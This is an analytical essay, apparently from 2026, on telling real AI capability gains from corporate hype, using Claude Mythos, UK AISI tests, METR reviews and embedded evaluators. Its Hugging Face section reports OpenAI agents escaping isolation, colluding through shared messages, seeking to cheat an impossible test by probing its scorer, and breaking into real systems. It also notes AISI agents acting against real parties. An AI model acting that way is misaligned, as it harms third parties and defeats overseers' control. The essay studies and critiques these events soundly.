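Cal Newport, a computer scientist, proposed the term "doom trolling" in June 2026 for companies that publicize alarming claims about their own products. Anthropic had just published a report about AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this because less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich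 a few shareholders.

Newport's dilemma leaves out a company that believes the danger is real but thinks a more reckless rival would take its place if it quit. He mocks that excuse in the Ford example without showing that it is false. Even if he is right that the companies are behaving badly, they can still build powerful models.

One of Newport's readers replied that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business was dangerous and continued for profit, so a company can believe in a danger and not stop. Another pointed out that those companies hid the danger, whereas AI companies advertise it. The second reader has a point, because companies usually keep quiet about dangers that would drive customers away. AI companies therefore probably expect their warnings to do them little commercial harm, and perhaps some good.

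### What a warning costs

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. A costly signal is an action that would burden someone more if they had nothing to back it up. Akerlof's guarantee is an example, because the seller of a bad car would have to pay for more repairs than the seller of a good one.

A warning without supporting evidence can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a passenger tells the driver that the road is icy. But a developer that is raising money wants investors to think its model is powerful even if it isn't. If it would issue the warning in either case, the warning should barely change a listener's opinion of the model. This is a reason to ignore the warning, but not to conclude that the model is weak.

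A company that refuses to sell a model loses sales, and it loses more if the model is strong. Suppose a strong model would earn $500 million in its first six months and a weak one $50 million, and the publicity from withholding either is worth $100 million. The company with the weak model gains $50 million by withholding it, while the company with the strong one loses $400 million. On these invented figures, withholding would suggest a weak model, unless the strong one was so dangerous that releasing it might lose its developer even more money through lawsuits or lost trust. An outsider who doesn't know whether the model is dangerous can't tell which explanation is right.

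In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It instead gave access to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Ingram reports that Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model, and promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Free use costs Anthropic only the computing, which is probably less than the list price, and it introduces the model to some of the richest potential customers. The donations are cash, but $4 million is very little for a company hoping to be worth a trillion dollars.

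Letting skilled outsiders try the model was a better signal than any of this spending, because Apple and Google can tell whether a model finds real flaws in their software, and a bluffing company would have more reason to keep them away. But their access is only indirect evidence for everyone else, because partners may not publish a disappointing result.

### Claude Mythos and its critics

When Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, it claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Thomas Friedman of The New York Times called Anthropic's decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that if Mythos became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organization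 could hack major infrastructure.

The next day Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the demonstration had been easier than a real attack, because the testers had turned off sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it doesn't expose the rest of the computer. He also argued that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He felt that "we were played", but he also called the demonstration proof that governments and companies needed to get their rules and defences in order, so he wasn't dismissing the capability.

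Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, adds that the skill wasn't new. He cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of the known vulnerabilities it received, and Anthropic's earlier statement that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown ones. On a standard cybersecurity test, Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent, which he considers solid progress but not a "nightmarish leap". However, the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent. The gain looks larger when measured by failures, so this test alone doesn't settle whether it was "incremental".

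Newport's strongest evidence seemed to be that small, cheap models had found the same flaws. Stanislav Fort, a security researcher, tested eight existing models on a decades-old flaw that Anthropic had publicized in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight detected it. Newport also cited a similar finding by the head of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A commenter objected that this was the same experiment reported twice, and quoted a caveat from Fort's company, AISLE. The experimenters had shown the models the piece of code that contained the flaw, often with a hint, while Mythos had to search an entire program.

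The difference is like that between spotting an error in an underlined sentence and finding it in a long book. AISLE itself called its results an upper limit on what the small models would achieve searching without help. It argued that good surrounding software can narrow the search, and that both its own system and Anthropic's do this. But according to the reader, AISLE didn't show its small models carrying out that step. The experiment therefore supports Marcus's version of the objection, which mentions the simplified setting, better than Newport's.

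Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. A government body soon published tests of some of these claims.

### What the UK tests answered

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't sell AI, but it depends on developers for early access to their models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a small target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos had little advantage over its rivals on easier tasks of this kind.

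The harder kind imitates a whole attack. A simulation called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including results on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier Mythos had failed to finish.

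| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 steps on average | Never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not reported |

With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 more than a third of the time, even if the two versions of Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved, because no model had finished it before.

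These results partly answer the objection that Mythos was only an incremental advance. An attacker gains much more from a finished break-in than from one that stops halfway, and Opus 4.6 never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also compares the models with AISI's February estimate that the length of cybersecurity task a model could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. But the estimate for long tasks depends on only six tasks, and AISI doesn't know whether the jump is the start of a faster trend.

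GPT-5.5's result also counts against the more dramatic accounts of Mythos. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's first score about a month later, which suggests that Anthropic had a short lead rather than a unique weapon. Marcus was therefore right that Mythos wasn't far ahead of every other model, but this shouldn't reassure anyone worried about attacks, because two companies now had such a model.

His objection that the test conditions were easy still holds. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders or defensive software, the model started with access to the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Friedman's fear that criminals could hack any major infrastructure therefore goes well beyond what the tests showed.

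The published results include no open-weight models, so they don't show how far behind those models were. Epoch AI's October comparison suggests a gap of about half a year. AISI didn't check Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, so readers still depended mainly on Anthropic and the companies that received the reports for evidence of it.

Ingram thinks Anthropic may have exaggerated for commercial reasons and may also have built a dangerous model. The US Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve held an emergency meeting with bankers about Mythos, which he reads as a sign that informed people took the model seriously. The meeting is weak evidence, because the officials could have been reacting to the same announcement as everyone else. AISI's tests are stronger evidence for his view. Together, the tests show a real advance in a capability that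 Anthropic had an interest in describing as frighteningly as possible.

### The Hugging Face incident as publicity

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's later summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. They were running with reduced safeguards.

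OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities." In Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said OpenAI was continuing a campaign it had begun with GPT-2. He believes OpenAI calls its technology dangerous to convey that it is powerful and deserves large investments and special treatment from regulators. Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, called the announcement "scare tactics" and said there were reasons to doubt the story.

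Thickstun objected to how OpenAI told the story, but he accepted that the break-in happened. In the same interview, he said that language models were getting quite good at finding security flaws and that people could use this ability to break into systems, "as we see here". He also expected defenders to benefit from the same tools.

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, also accused OpenAI of marketing, but for nearly the opposite reason. OpenAI (2026) had titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The National quotes Gebru as calling this "a masterclass in branding and marketing". In her view, Hugging Face had caught OpenAI using bots to break into its systems. She had expected that someone might go to prison, but the press was instead discussing "rogue" models and their capabilities. Marcus Hutchins,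 a security expert, made the same point, saying that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not his marketing team.

Thickstun thinks OpenAI exaggerated the event's importance, while Gebru thinks OpenAI made it sound more innocent than it was. Gebru's complaint depends on the break-in being real and serious, so citing her as a skeptic about the incident misreads her. Neither she nor Hutchins can settle the legal question of whether anyone at OpenAI committed a crime.

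### What the August reports established

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, alongside one by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, during which the three examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and a large store of messages the agents had left for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

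Each agent's task in the test was to break into a program by exploiting one particular flaw. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs, and many agents given those programs looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

It is now hard to doubt that the break-in happened. Hugging Face reported it and went to the police before OpenAI had said anything. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had publicly played down Mythos in April, so he wasn't in the habit of repeating frightening stories about closed models. OpenAI also made admissions that reflected badly on it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the behaviour had begun more than two months earlier, and that it was a failure of alignment as well as security. These admissions are more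 credible because they invite regulators and customers to ask why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

AISI had a similar, smaller incident. In July it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI had no product to promote, and the incident was embarrassing for a body whose job is to test models safely, so it is much less likely that OpenAI invented the general behaviour for publicity.

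The incident is less useful as a measure of capability. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face's systems belonged to a real company, which did notice the intruders. But the agents used login details left exposed online, and hundreds of them worked for days on computing power that few attackers could afford. Jared Kubin, an investor whom Marcus quotes, blamed elementary mistakes in OpenAI's security. Getting past a badly protected system takes less skill than getting past a well-protected one, though the agents still had to sustain a complicated effort without human direction.

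Outsiders can't repeat the event either. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of it, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't run that model. OpenAI's lack of plans to sell the prototype counts slightly against the publicity theory, though investors might still have been impressed. Because outsiders can't repeat the event, AISI's repeated trials are better evidence of what models can do.

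The independent report has other weaknesses, most of which its authors point out. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove any non-public information, although they say the report notes any cuts that were important to their conclusions. They had so much material that they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it, and they warn that its summaries may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities." The counts of agents and messages are more reliable because they come from stored records. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to have much more access, including the ability to run every model involved and to interview staff. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

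### Talk of "civilizations"

The retellings went much further than the reports. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, wrote a popular account in which three "secret AI civilizations" arose at OpenAI one after another, and the last took over part of the company. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints a reply by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth objects to descriptions of agents as giddy with excitement, desperately wanting things, or dying. He argues that such language distracts people from the poor security that allowed the attack and misleads them about why the agents acted as they did.

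Seth also wrote that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that developers must greatly improve how they contain models during tests. He therefore doesn't dispute the facts. Replacing "civilization" with "about 1,200 programs that left messages in a shared store" removes only the suggestion of a society with its own feelings and loyalties. It doesn't change the break-in or its consequences for Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues also use some of this vocabulary, writing for instance that agents "expressed great excitement", but they quote an agent's written reasoning as evidence, so readers can judge for themselves.

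Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, collected more examples in October. Congressman Ted Lieu had written that the agents "selected a leader" and "had kamikaze agents", and a policy advocate had seen "a whole emergent AI society" in the messages. An OpenAI manager had called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security". Higgins blames such reactions on a readiness to believe the industry's stories about its own power, much like Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype. He also points out, correctly, that the METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how much damage the attack did. Gebru and Hutchins would most want answers to those questions.

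But Higgins goes too far in the other direction when he writes that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do" and weren't really hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated from one another and that their instructions limited them to the specified flaw. One OpenAI researcher said earlier training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they did so here. But neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had asked for this behaviour.

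## How risk advocates can tell capability trends from inflated claims

People who warn that AI could become dangerous often distrust the companies that build it, but much of their evidence comes from those companies. Outsiders normally can't see how fast an unreleased model at OpenAI or Anthropic is improving, or how much one model is helping to build the next. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so people need evidence from inside the companies.

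An advocate who repeats this evidence can be accused of what Vinsel calls criti-hype, advertising a product by warning about it. Exposing an exaggeration also carries a risk, because listeners who already suspect that AI is hype may take it as proof that the capabilities aren't real. Anyone who pointed out in October 2025 that GPT-5 had not solved ten Erdős problems was right, but a listener could easily have concluded that no model would ever solve one.

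Keeping quiet about a false claim is probably worse than speaking up. An advocate who lets one pass because it helps the cause is acting much like the network engineers who left UUNET's growth figure uncorrected, and will lose credibility when someone else corrects the claim.

### Rob Wiblin's account of Claude Mythos

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote about Claude Mythos when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. A critic in the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI risk, replied that Wiblin had mostly restated Anthropic's claims. The critic thinks readers should treat a company's launch documents as advertising, though not everything in them is false.

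The most specific objection concerns the Firefox web browser. Wiblin reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could turn a bug it had found in Firefox into a serious attack 1 percent of the time, while Mythos could do so 72 percent. The critic pointed out that Anthropic had used an imitation of Firefox that lacked some critical defences. Mythos nearly always relied on the same two bugs, and when Anthropic removed them, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4 percent of the time.

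Anthropic produced both figures, so the company was more forthcoming here than the advocate. The 72 percent measures how well Mythos exploits good bugs, and the 4.4 percent measures how well it does without the two best ones. Neither measures what it could do to a fully defended browser. The critic didn't give Opus 4.6's score without the two bugs, so readers can't conclude that the real improvement was from 1 to 4.4 percent. Wiblin could have reported both figures and still argued that Mythos was a clear advance.

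Wiblin also went further than Anthropic. He argued that Mythos could probably break out of most software meant to confine it, since that software also has undiscovered flaws. The critic thought better tools for finding flaws would help people confine models. Wiblin also thought that a release might raise Anthropic's yearly revenue from about $30 billion to hundreds of billions, so withholding Mythos out of caution would be very expensive. The critic saw no basis for the estimate and suggested that the model might not have been ready. Later tests by the UK AI Security Institute showed that Mythos was a real advance, but they have no bearing on the revenue estimate.

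Another objection was that Mythos did significantly worse on the 20% of benchmark questions it was least likely to have memorised. Memorisation may therefore have raised its overall score, though unfamiliar questions can also be harder.

One reader answered that the critic had examined the case for powerful AI more strictly than the case against it. The reader asked why Anthropic would admit mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered if its reports were only advertising. The reader also asked what research would convince the critic that the excitement was reasonable, which the critic hadn't specified. Advocates should likewise be able to say what result would make them less worried.

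### When an outside check supports the companies

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that builds better versions of itself with little or no human help. Mowshowitz thinks RSI would probably kill everyone if it came soon. As an outside check on what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying, he cites METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which he considers consistent with their statements. He argues that people with inside information had been warning for some time, so nobody should have been surprised that METR's researchers became alarmed after seeing similar information.

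The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main measurement. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this estimate very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

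Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only with scores from models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress.

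METR also found an apparent error in the opposite direction. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

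METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but says the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. A developer can therefore have reasons to exaggerate capabilities in a product launch and understate them in a safety report. A reader who automatically discounted every figure from Anthropic would have moved further from METR's estimate.

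### Five questions about a claim

An advocate can ask these questions about a claim without first deciding whether the company is honest. Who measured the result? Who chose the tasks? Can outsiders reproduce the result? What would have counted as a failure? Does the tester publish unfavourable results?

The choice of tasks matters even when the scoring is fair, because a company can pick tasks that its model does well. Selective publication can also make luck look like skill. Suppose a model has no ability and a 5 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. If its developer runs 20 independent tests and publishes only the passes, the chance of having at least one pass to publish is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

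The table applies the questions to the Cryptoaiml operators' claim that their AI-generated trading tips were 98 percent accurate, Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, and a METR time horizon.

| | 98 percent accuracy | Claude "leads" 26 percent | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured it? | Apparently nobody | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | METR |
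| Who chose the tasks? | No known tasks | Anthropic, from its own work | METR |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | No | Not without Anthropic's records | Partly |
| What would a failure look like? | Losses, which a fake platform could hide | A low or unchanged share | A new model that does no better than an old one |
| Are unfavourable results published? | No | Some | Yes |

The trading claim fails on every question. It doesn't define what counts as accurate, and a tip that a price will rise could be right after a day and wrong after a month. Investors had no real test of the claim until they tried to withdraw their money.

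Anthropic's figure is much more informative. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses an Epoch AI scale running from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, or "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, and put 26 percent of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It put over 90 percent at AL3 or above, and found no area of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

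Rating work as AL3 or AL4 requires judgment, and Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings. If their ratings had become more lenient since February, the share could have risen without any change in the work. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders could test the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' answers.

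Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of all working time, and Claude now finishes them instantly while everything else takes as long as before. The research would then take 74 percent as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude only halved the time for those tasks, the speed-up would be about 1.15 times. The actual speed-up could be larger than either figure, because Claude helps with most of the other work.

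Staff opinions are a poor substitute for that missing measurement. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's estimate of about two is better, and an advocate who leaves it out and quotes the 12 is choosing the more alarming number.

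METR's time horizons do best on the five questions. Outsiders have reanalysed METR's results, and anyone can try a released model on similar tasks, though repeating the work in full would require METR's tasks and its records of how long people took. METR has also published findings critical of developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse.

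METR still depends on AI companies in some ways. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers have given it free use of their models. Even so, an advocate can fairly write that the time horizon on self-contained software tasks has risen from one hour to at least 16 hours, though claiming that AI can now do two days of anyone's job would go well beyond the evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

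When a claim concerns an unreleased model or internal research, outsiders can usually answer the five questions only if the developer gives them access. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Agreeing on terms was difficult, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

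In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". NDTV reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The team still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish.

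A team with METR's access could check whether Anthropic's records support the 26 percent figure and whether the company left out disappointing test results, but it couldn't let the public repeat that check. McCandlish says the 11-week study was separate from this programme, but its redactions show that readers may see little of the evidence even when evaluators have seen a great deal.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations.

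- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
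- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looks like contract work. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide it just because it is unfavourable.

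Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

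These pilots could reveal whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its safeguards would catch the misbehaviour. They aren't designed to check the claims OpenAI advertises, such as how much human help a model needed with a mathematical proof. An advocate could cite a favourable report from Apollo as evidence about how the models behave, but not about how capable they are.

### What a legal audit would add

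Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. The White House accord they signed in September includes a voluntary pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Illinois is due to require outside audits from 2028.

How useful an audit is for judging capability depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety policy can confirm that it ran the tests it promised and kept the results. That would make a failed test harder to hide, but it wouldn't show that the tests were good. Checking Anthropic's 26 percent would also require an agreed way to decide when a model "leads" a task. Without one, two honest auditors could examine the same records and reach different percentages.
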